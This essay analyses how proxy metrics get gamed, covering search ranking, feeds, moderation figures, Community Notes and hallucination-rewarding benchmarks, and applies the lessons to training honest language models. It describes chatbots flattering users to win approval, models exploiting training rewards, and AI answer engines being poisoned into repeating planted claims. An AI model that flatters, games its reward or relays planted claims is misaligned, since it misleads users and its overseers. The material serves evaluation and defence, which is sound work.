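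In the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, a question-answering model rewarded only for correctness picked right answers more often but was not rewarded for explaining them well. Its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure, so its right answers were of limited use to readers who couldn't tell they were right.

Good evidence can also persuade. In the test on misconceptions, the bare correction almost always lost to well-written flattery, but the correction that gave reasons usually won. The reasons made the truth more persuasive, so a metric that penalised persuasiveness would have penalised them. Longer answers were also slightly more accurate among those Ibrahim and colleagues studied, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters. A blanket penalty on long or convincing answers would remove some of what makes answers good, so a developer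 needs to know how much the metric rewards each feature separately.

### An approval audit

A test of the present metric starts with about 500 questions that have checkable answers and resemble what users ask. The model receives each question in three versions: with no opinion from the user, with the user suggesting the right answer, and with the user suggesting a wrong one. If every user in the sample were mistaken, the true answer would nearly always disagree with the user, and no analysis could separate how much raters reward truth from how much they reward agreement. If the product uses profiles or memory, the test includes those as well.

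A user's opinion is sometimes evidence, so a model that takes it into account isn't necessarily flattering the user. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, compares how far a model's answer shifts when an opinion is attributed to the user with how far it shifts when the same opinion is attributed to a third party. Any extra shift toward the user's opinion comes from whose opinion it is.

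Developers can collect answers from the model before and after its training on approval, and have raters judge them under the usual conditions, including the time limit. Other people, with more time and access to sources, can then label each answer right or wrong without knowing its rating or which model wrote it. Two of them should independently label some of the same answers, because labeling errors make raters appear to care less about truth than they do.

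The next step is to calculate the four numbers for each version of the model. With 250 wrong answers from each version and false-positive rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two versions' rates is about 4.5 percentage points. A rise of 5 points could therefore be chance, but a rise of 10 would stand out.

A team can find out what raters reward by showing them pairs of answers and fitting a logistic regression like the one Sharma and colleagues used, with a handful of features instead of 23. Correctness comes from the independent labels, and agreement, length and stated confidence come from the text. Suppose the coefficients are 0.6 for being correct, 0.4 for agreeing with the user, 0.3 for each extra 100 words and 0.25 for sounding more certain. A right answer then beats an otherwise similar wrong one 65 per cent of the time. But a wrong answer that agrees with the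 user, runs 100 words longer and sounds more certain has a net advantage of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.35, and beats the right answer 59 per cent of the time. The regression should estimate the agreement coefficient separately for users who are right and users who are wrong, since only the second measures sycophancy.

Coefficients like these can be misleading, because longer answers may be better in ways that nobody recorded. For the largest coefficients, an editing test shows whether the feature itself affects ratings. The tester makes an answer longer without adding facts, or more confident without changing the claim, and new raters compare it with the original.

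A developer can get an idea of what training on the metric would do before starting. The developer can draw 64 answers to each question, use the metric to pick the best of the first 4, the first 16 and all 64, and have the independent labellers check the winners. If correctness levels off or falls between 16 and 64 while the score keeps climbing, higher scores have stopped bringing more correct answers at a fairly mild level of optimisation, and reinforcement learning usually optimises more strongly than that.

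## Precedents: gamed metrics in search ranking and content moderation

Search engines and social networks have ranked other people's writing by measurable proxies since the 1990s. Each time a company fixed its metric, publishers shifted to gaming whatever the new version still did not verify. Developers can use this history to guess where an honesty metric will be gamed.

### PageRank and link farms

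Early search engines matched the words in a query against the words on a page, so site owners added keywords, and some put thousands of them in text that visitors could not see. Google's founders wanted a signal that a site owner could not simply type in. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) proposed using links as a measure of "human interest and attention", since people tend to link to pages they find worth reading.

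PageRank gives page p the score

r(p) = α Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of pages that q links to, and N is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor α is usually 0.85, so each page passes on 85 per cent of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. Every page also receives the same small fixed amount.

That fixed amount makes it easy to exploit the formula and raise the score of a page that no reader has taken any interest in. A page with no incoming links scores s = 0.15/N. Suppose somebody creates 1,000 such pages that each link only to one target. Each passes on 0.85s, so the target scores s + 1,000 × 0.85s = 851s, or 851 times as much as an unlinked page. If the target links back to all 1,000, part of its score returns to it through them, so its score t satisfies t = 851s + 0.85²t, which gives about 3,067s.

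Spam sites achieved high PageRank scores, although many people had thought PageRank resistant to manipulation because small local changes to the web's links barely affect most scores. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) sorted 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003 into 20 tiers by PageRank and inspected 50 from each. Almost a fifth of the usable sites sampled from the second-highest tier were spam, as were about half of those from the ninth and tenth.

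### Trust that starts from vetted sites

TrustRank, the proposed remedy, changes one term of the formula. It divides the fixed amount among a small set of sites that a person has inspected and approved, instead of giving every page an equal share. The 1,000 pages of the link farm then have nothing to pass on to their target. Other sites can earn trust only through a chain of links that begins at an approved site, and the trust shrinks with each step.

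Gyöngyi and colleagues looked for starting sites whose links led to much of the rest of the web. The search turned up a lot of spam, because spammers had copied a whole web directory to look well connected. After discarding sites that no major directory listed, the researchers inspected the top 1,250 and kept 178, each run by an identifiable institution, such as a university, a government body or a company, which made the site less likely to decay. With these 178 sites as the only source of trust, the top five tiers of the ranking contained virtually no spam.

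One of the researchers made all the spam judgements himself, after watching professional spam-hunters at work. A larger limitation is that the test used a snapshot of the web from before anyone had a reason to game TrustRank. The paper already described two ways to game it. Spammers can post links in the comments of a respectable but unmoderated site. They can also build a "honey pot", a useful page, such as a copy of technical documentation, that attracts honest links and passes the trust on through hidden links.

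Spammers have since found more ways to exploit the trust given to other sites. Google's current spam policies prohibit buying links, giving away products in exchange for links, and posting forum comments with links in the signature. They also prohibit buying an expired domain to exploit its former owner's reputation, for example by putting casino content on a former elementary school's site. Gyöngyi and colleagues had preferred institutions for their stability, but an institution can let its web address lapse. Other spammers rent space on a site that is still respectable, which Fortune (2024) described under the name "SEO parasites", after search engine optimisation (SEO), the trade of making pages rank well.

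For users outside the European Economic Area, a Google reviewer can penalise pages that engage in this last practice. For users inside it, Google may instead treat those pages as separate from the host site, so that they rank on their own merits. The second method removes the advantage that made the practice worth paying for, without penalising anyone or harming pages that were good anyway.

Deriving trust from vetted sites also puts honest new sites at a disadvantage. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gave them zero unless they were starting sites. *Topical TrustRank*, a later refinement, points out that the method favours communities with many approved sites, and proposes calculating trust separately for each topic. An honesty metric built from a small set of expert-checked answers would probably have a similar bias towards the subjects the experts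 chose.

### Raters who test the ranking

Google also targeted poor content directly. Its Panda update of 2011 demoted sites with thin or copied text, Penguin in 2012 demoted sites with manufactured links, and a series of "helpful content" updates began in 2022. Google employs people to judge whether such changes improve results. More than 10,000 raters take part in hundreds of thousands of tests a year, according to a Google video transcribed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Video On Google Search Quality Evaluators/Raters*. A rater often uses the standards in a published manual to compare two sets of results for the same query, one from the current system and one from the proposed version.

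Google says these ratings do not directly affect where any page appears. They are used only to evaluate the ranking system as a whole. This makes the raters harder to game, because a site owner who influenced one rater would gain nothing.

However, the separation is not complete. A former rater claims in Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)* that Google has publicly acknowledged giving its algorithms the ratings as examples of good and bad results. If so, some of the ratings are training data. Even if not, using ratings to choose among hundreds of thousands of possible changes is a form of optimisation. The raters' manual is also public, so a site can imitate the signs of expertise that raters look for.

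### A year of product reviews

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how well these defences held. About every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, the researchers collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They got Google's results through Startpage, a service that passes them on. They counted affiliate links, which pay a site a commission when a reader buys something, because these links give reviewers a reason to put rank ahead of quality.

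| Source of pages | Share with affiliate links | Share that look like reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| ChatNoir, a simple research engine | 18% | 39% |
| A large sample of the web | 2.35% | 7% |

The gap between 29 and 2.35 per cent is partly an artefact, because someone who searches for reviews should get reviews, and reviews often carry affiliate links. ChatNoir, which ranks pages by their text alone and which nobody bothers to game, is a fairer comparison. But it also returned fewer reviews than Google. If affiliate links rise in proportion to reviews, that difference would account for about 7 of the 11 percentage points between the two engines. Bing's figure is harder to explain this way.

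Average page quality fell towards the top of the results. Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive text, although the researchers stress that these trends across many thousands of pages can't predict the rank of any single one. They also classified the sites that appeared most often. In Google's results, 9 per cent of these sites were outright spam and another 16 per cent were "review farms", which publish low-effort product lists in bulk. In Bing's, 23 per cent were spam.

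After several of Google's updates, affiliate links in its results dropped sharply and some spam sites disappeared, but affiliate pages then slowly regained ground until the next update. Many of the spam sites had started as seemingly genuine review sites and only later switched to mass-produced pages, so they would have passed an early inspection. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the sites that appeared frequently in the results. Bevendorff and colleagues took this to suggest that adding a cheap review section to a respectable publication was good business.

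Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam by the end of the year, and the heaviest users of affiliate links in Bing's results had cut back by almost 70 per cent. But the vocabulary on the pages became less varied throughout the year in all the commercial engines' results. The companies may have reduced the kind of spam that is easy to count while the writing around it got worse.

### Writing for AI answer engines

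Answer engines such as Google's AI Overviews retrieve web pages, summarise them and cite some of them. Publishers now try to get their pages cited, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) recounts early research by Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that authoritative language, quotations, citations and statistics can affect whether a page appears in an answer. These features often accompany good evidence in honest writing, but anyone can add them to a page that has none.

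*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) presents a method for rewriting pages to gain citations and acknowledges that people could use it to fabricate citations or insert unsupported claims. Its instructions to the rewriting model forbid this, but a spammer could delete that line.

Thomas Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, published by the BBC in February 2026, shows how little effort some manipulation takes. Germain, a technology reporter, wrote on his personal website that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. He told Scientific American that both Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Companies had found the same trick. PPC Land reports that a company could get Google's AI Overviews to call it the best in its field by publishing an article that said so, even on its own site.

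Nobody else had written about journalists eating hot dogs, so the systems had no competing source. Manipulation seems harder on subjects that many sources cover. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most GEO methods were ineffective or harmful, while ordinary search optimisation still worked. This suggests that whether an engine retrieves a page matters more than how the page is phrased. An attacker can sometimes get content retrieved without owning a website. In one study of answer engines, about 30 per cent of citations on political queries went to user-generated content, which includes forums where anybody can post.

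Readers are also less likely to catch the error. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1 per cent of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source it cited. When no summary appeared, 15 per cent clicked an ordinary result. A citation may therefore make readers more confident even though almost nobody opens it.

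The defences against manipulation of AI answers resemble those that search engines used in the 2000s. In May 2026 Google extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, as Search Engine Land reported in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes a filter that sorts retrieved pages before the model writes its answer. The filter keeps some pages as normal evidence, uses suspicious ones only for claims that nothing else supports, and discards the rest. If such filters become common, publishers will start writing pages to pass them.

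### Feeds that reward reactions

Search engines try to measure whether a page answers a question, but social networks have mostly ranked posts by engagement, meaning how likely users are to click, comment or share. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", particularly conversations between friends and family. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* used internal documents to report in 2021 how Facebook scored these interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty, with further multipliers for how closely the two people were connected.

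Without those multipliers, a post with 200 likes and no other engagement earns 200 points. A post with 20 likes, ten angry reactions and five long comments from people arguing earns 20 + 50 + 150 = 220. The formula scores an argument like any other conversation because it counts comments regardless of their content.

The chief executive of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that a divisive article about things white people say had done far better than his company's other work, and that his staff felt pressure to produce more like it. Facebook's own researchers reported that political parties in Europe had changed their messages. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent, and blamed the new ranking. The researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

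Facebook's staff proposed giving less weight to predicted chains of resharing, and the company did this for health and civic posts. According to an internal note from 2020, however, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change more widely if it would substantially reduce meaningful social interactions, the metric that the change was meant to repair.

Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* in 2021 that Facebook cut the weight it gave the angry reaction from five points to four in 2018, and to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. At least for this signal, rewarding anger had not made users more active.

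Facebook's documents can't show what people would have preferred to see, since nobody had asked them about individual posts. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and asked them about individual tweets. They collected tweets from each person's ranked feed and the latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The users answered questions about both sets for themselves, rather than guessing at an average user's taste.

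Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, against 38 per cent. Users said the political tweets picked by the algorithm made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer them to those in the chronological feed. Across all subjects, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was a weak guide to preference in general and a bad one for political tweets.

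Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. Anger and hostility declined, but the new ranking may have favoured tweets that agreed with the user's existing views. The audit of chatbot ratings found a similar weakness. A platform that relies on users' considered opinions instead of their impulsive reactions gets less outrage but possibly more flattery.

Turning off ranking does not solve the problem either. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. An unranked feed has no metric to game, but it does not limit sources that post constantly.

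### Counting removals

Platforms publish figures to show that they remove posts that break their rules. The easiest figure to collect is the number of removals. Others are the share of removed posts that the platform found before any user complained (the proactive rate) and the speed of removal. All of these describe the platform's activity. To measure what users experience, platforms estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content, by having people label the content in a random sample of views.

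Suppose a platform has a billion views a month, of which a million are of posts that break its rules. Most of those million views come from a few hundred popular posts that are hard to judge. The managers set targets for the number of removals, their speed and the proactive rate. The moderation team responds by lowering the threshold of an automated classifier, which now deletes another 40,000 posts as soon as they appear. Of these, 10,000 break no rules, and the other 30,000 do but would have been seen by almost nobody.

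| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Proactive rate | 80% | 90% |
| Removed within 24 hours | 50% | 75% |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Wrongful removals | 2,000 | 12,000 |

Every target improves, users meet as much violating content as before, and six times as many people lose a post that broke no rule.

A platform's moderation activity can differ widely from its effect. In late 2020 Facebook reported that it had found about 95 per cent of the hate speech it removed before anyone complained. Internal documents from 2021, published by the *Wall Street Journal*, estimated that it was acting on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of the hate speech on the site. Both figures can be true because the first covers only the posts that were removed. If a platform removes 5 hateful posts out of 100 and finds nearly all of those 5 by itself, its proactive rate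 is about 95 per cent. Facebook replied that prevalence was the figure to watch, and that it had fallen.

Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts, is the better measure, though a platform can lower it without making anything better for users. If the platform narrows its rules, some posts stop counting as violations. If it adds harmless videos, total views rise and the share falls. Prevalence is also expensive to measure because violations are rare. At 0.1 per cent, a labelled sample of 100,000 views contains about 100 violations, with a standard error of about 10, so a real fall of a tenth would be hard to tell from chance. Prevalence also doesn't count wrongful removals.

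In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that one or two in every ten of the company's removals may have been mistakes. Meta then relaxed its automated enforcement, and that spring it reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while the prevalence of most kinds of violation had stayed roughly level. This looks like the worked example in reverse. But Meta had also loosened some of its rules at the same time, so prevalence may have stayed level partly because less content counted as a violation.

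### What German and European law asked platforms to report

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which took full effect in January 2018, set speed targets for content moderation. Large social networks had to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Companies could be fined up to 50 million euros for systematic failures. The law set no fine for deleting lawful posts, so critics predicted that platforms would delete posts whenever they were in doubt.

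The first reports, for the first half of 2018, don't support the simplest version of that prediction. YouTube removed 27 per cent of the roughly 215,000 items users reported under the law, and Twitter acted on 11 per cent of about 265,000. A company deleting everything doubtful would probably have removed more. But the reports don't show how many removals were wrong, because the law did not require that information, and they leave out most of the posts the companies deleted under their own rules.

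When a metric depends on complaints, a company can also improve its figures by making it harder to complain. Facebook's report counted only 1,704 reported items, far fewer than the others. In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company 2 million euros for incomplete reporting. The form for complaints under the law had been hard to find, and Facebook had left out many complaints made through its ordinary reporting button.

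The European Union's Digital Services Act, which replaced most of the German law in 2024, sets no general deadline in hours. It requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. They must also report how many users contested a decision and how often the platform reversed itself. In the worked example, the platform would have to report the last row of the table, which would make the case for lowering the threshold look much weaker.

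A platform's reported error rate for content moderation depends on how the platform calculates it. Suppose it removes 80,000 posts, 12,000 of them (15 per cent) wrongly. Inspecting a random sample of removals would show roughly that rate. If the platform instead counts successful appeals, and 5 per cent of the people who wrongly lost a post appeal and win, it will find 600 errors and can report a rate of 0.75 per cent. Model auditors should be just as suspicious of error rates based on user complaints, particularly when a persuasive wrong answer gives users no reason to complain.

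### Community Notes

Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, is designed to avoid rewarding popularity alone. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, because a simple majority would let the larger political side decide. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking, and Meta has adopted a version of it.

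The calculation adapts a technique that film recommenders use to guess what a viewer will like. As *Birdwatch* (2022) sets out, the system predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint, which the system works out from the ratings alone, without labels such as left and right. When the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and raises the predicted rating. i_n is the part of the note's helpfulness that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. A recommender would use the whole prediction to decide what to show each person, but Community Notes uses only i_n and shows the note to everybody if i_n reaches 0.40.

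The system finds these numbers by minimising the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty on large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) lists penalty weights of 0.15 for i_u and i_n and 0.03 for the viewpoint terms. Because the viewpoint terms are penalised less, the system uses them to explain ratings where it can, and a note gets a high score of its own only when viewpoint can't account for its ratings.

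A small calculation shows the effect. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ is 0.2, the penalties apply once per rating, and equally lenient raters are in two camps at +1 and −1.

| Ratings a note receives | Share "helpful" | Score i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 raters from each camp, three quarters of each in favour | 75% | 0.48 | Yes |
| 90 from the first camp, all in favour; 10 from the second, all against | 90% | 0.24 | No |
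| The same 100, plus 10 more supporters from the first camp | 91% | 0.23 | No |
| The same 100, plus 10 supporters who pose as members of the second camp | 91% | 0.45 | Yes |

The note with 90 per cent approval fails while the one with 75 per cent passes, and recruiting more supporters from the same side doesn't change that. But ten accounts can get the divisive note published if they first vote with the second camp on other notes for a while. A sensible attacker will therefore fake diverse support instead of recruiting more supporters.

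X knows about this problem and has added defences around the core calculation. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation, lists several. One checks for cliques of accounts that rate the same notes together, and another delays a provisionally helpful note while more ratings come in. The evidence that real attacks have happened is weaker than the mathematical case that they could. In 2023 *Wired* reported that some contributors were coordinating their votes, and in 2025 Elon Musk, X's owner, said that governments and the media were gaming the system, but gave no evidence.

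Published notes are mostly accurate on COVID-19 vaccines, the one medical subject where researchers have checked closely. Allen and colleagues (2024) had experts examine 205 notes and found 97.5 per cent entirely accurate. Agreement across viewpoints seems to work as a proxy for truth here, though it presumably works less well when both sides share a false belief.

Coverage is much weaker. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of 1.76 million notes had never been published, though many of those were probably poor or unnecessary. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which someone had written an accurate note, and found that X had not shown the note to all users in 74 per cent of cases. When one side rejects the truth about a subject, an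 accurate note does not get the support from both sides that it needs to be shown.

Waiting for agreement also takes time. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that a published note cut a post's later reposts by 46 per cent but its total reposts by only about a tenth, because most of the spread had already happened. *Community Notes* (2025) describes how writers gain standing when raters find their notes helpful and lose it when they don't. This gives writers some reason to avoid the subjects where notes are most likely to stall.

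*Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes a technical limit. X represents viewpoint on a single scale to avoid reading patterns into sparse data. If people divide over a dispute in a way that has little to do with the main political split, a single scale can't represent both divisions, and agreement across the political split may hide disagreement over the dispute.

### What carries over to training a model

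A search engine faces millions of independent opponents. It can demote their pages, but it can't stop them from trying again after the next update, and it can't return the web to an earlier version. An AI developer has more control, because it decides how strongly to optimise the model, can stop when the true score levels off, and can go back to an earlier version of the model after finding an exploit.

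In other respects the developer is worse off than a search engine. A site owner has to guess at the ranking formula from a few shifting positions, whereas a model in reinforcement learning gets a score for every answer, perhaps millions of them. Secrecy therefore protects a training reward much less than it protects a search ranking. A spammer's trick also benefits only one site at first, and rivals may report it, whereas a trick that raises the reward in training can appear in all of a model's answers at once, with no competitors to report it.

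Penalties also work differently in training than in search. Google's threat to remove a site works partly by deterring other site owners, who can weigh the risk. A penalty in training directly changes the model that receives it, and the change depends on what the detector can identify. Once a model searches the web, its developer also has to deal with the people who try to manipulate Google's rankings, and to judge sources that somebody may have written to mislead the model.

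Google uses raters to test its ranking but does not use their scores to rank individual pages. This practice also suits model training well, since a developer can keep some expert judgements out of the reward and use them only to check the reward's effect. The judgements give less protection against gaming each time the developer bases a decision on them, and the same must be true of Google's ratings.

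A developer could apply bridging to people's ratings of a model's answers by fitting the Community Notes formula to them and rewarding only the part that viewpoint doesn't explain. This would remove the advantage of telling each side what it wants to hear. The model could still be rewarded for flattery that both sides enjoy and for confident fabrications that neither can check, and it might learn to give bland answers to questions on which one side is right. For questions with a known answer, checking the model's response against that answer is better than relying on ratings.

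Prevalence can be applied to models almost unchanged, as the share of answers users receive that contain a false or misleading claim. A model's score on a fixed test of rare trick questions can improve a great deal without changing that share. Wrongful removals correspond to needless refusals. A model that declines every doubtful question will rarely state anything false, just as a platform that deletes every doubtful post will have little violating content left. In both cases, someone has to decide how heavily the score should penalize a needless removal or refusal relative to a violating post or false answer.

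## Choose a scoring rule under which admitting doubt pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a false answer scores the same as "I don't know". Under that rule, a model should never abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove this formally in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Whatever the model believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero. For example, a model with no idea of someone's birthday still gains 1/365 of a point on average by naming a date.

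Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. They argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers choose models by scores that reward guessing. Their remedy starts from the old practice of taking points off for wrong answers in school exams.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

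p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L).

The confidence threshold t is therefore 50 per cent for L = 1, 75 per cent for L = 3 and 90 per cent for L = 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. On a multiple-choice test with four options, L = 1/3 gives a threshold of 25 per cent, so blind guesses score zero on average.

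Choosing L means deciding how many right answers it takes to offset one wrong answer. If a right answer saves a technician ten minutes and a wrong one wastes half an hour, L is 3 and the model should answer only when it is at least 75 per cent sure. A tester can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting t from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − t converts them to the penalty version.

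Here are two imaginary models on the same 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 10 | −80 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

A ranks first on accuracy. But it has five more right answers than B and 35 more wrong ones, so B scores higher once L exceeds 5/35, or one seventh. B is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than a seventh as much harm as a right one does good.

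Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2 per cent. o4-mini leads by almost five points on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini leads by more than 50 when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones (L = 1). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) had earlier reported the same ranking with somewhat different figures.

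The researchers then told both models that only right answers counted and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8 per cent right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2, so its earlier accuracy had been lower because it declined questions, not because it knew less. Guessing raised its share of right answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56, which means it was right on fewer than one in ten of the questions it had previously declined. Declining those questions would score better than guessing unless the penalty for a wrong answer was very small.

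### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations used in four influential leaderboards, the public tables that rank models, as they stood in mid-2025. Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for admitting doubt. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option. SWE-bench tests whether models can repair real software, and a model that submits a broken repair scores the same as one that admits it could not find the fault.

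The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" would therefore probably score lower than a fair reply containing hallucinations.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their results. This doesn't make up for scoring the answers on accuracy alone, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0 per cent confidence would have no calibration error.

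Ten evaluations are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards has since stopped updating. Kalai and colleagues also point out that large test collections contain some questions on which "I don't know" is the right answer. Still, the ten include tests whose scores OpenAI and Google regularly quote when they release a model. A separate hallucination test is unlikely to change much while those tests reward guessing, so Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks rescored.

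### Facts that appear only once

Better data alone would not solve the problem, because pretraining leaves errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing the tasks of writing and recognising valid statements. A model whose probabilities match the statistics of its training text can also detect valid statements, since it gives them higher probability. If it does this poorly for some kind of fact, it must also write many false statements of that kind. In their main theorem, the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at detecting valid statements.

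Birthdays are hard to predict because knowing a million of them does not help with the next. For arbitrary facts like these, the theorem implies that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once matters because it can be used to estimate how many the text omits, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times.

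The result applies to a model straight after pretraining, before its developer has taught it when to abstain. It doesn't apply to a model that abstains when asked about unfamiliar birthdays. The theorem also doesn't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model stores the information badly.

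### Stating the rule in the question

Test questions have normally left out the penalty for errors, so the model has to answer or abstain without that information. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are test questions that include the scoring for errors and abstentions. With a penalty of L = 1, the question would end with a note that right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 per cent likely to be right. A tester can then ask the same question with several different penalties and see whether the model abstains more often as the penalty rises.

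They tested whether this changes which models look better. In February 2026 they ran four frontier models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple precaution against hallucination. With the precaution, the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It submitted the first answer if they did and said "I don't know" if they didn't. Each cell shows the average score per question without the precaution and then with it.

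| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

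The precaution lowered all four models' scores on ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. Subtracting the L = 1 score from the L = 0 score gives the share of wrong answers, which fell from 28 to 9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a ten-point loss and probably dropped the precaution.

When the rule was stated, the precaution raised every score, including those at L = 3 and L = 9. But the gains at L = 0 come from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so in that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers.

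At L = 1 the precaution also helped every model when the question did not state the rule. A tester who deducted points silently would therefore also have favoured it, so most of the case for the precaution rests on the penalty rather than the open rubric. But models do act on the rule when it is stated. Mentioning the penalty in the question raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 at L = 1, about as much as the precaution did when the penalty was not mentioned. Gemini 3 Pro gained only three points from the mention.

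The four models almost always abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, while answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored zero. The researchers changed only the prompts and did not train the models on the new scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much training could reduce this overconfidence.

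### When nobody states the stakes

People hardly ever tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated scoring rule are closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and guess otherwise, and still do well on every test that states its rule.

The table gives some reason to worry about this. Without the rule, which is how users normally ask, Grok 4 was wrong on 47 per cent of the questions. A plain request not to guess may fail as well. *Why language models hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint of the *Nature* article, reports that an open model, asked for the lead author's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

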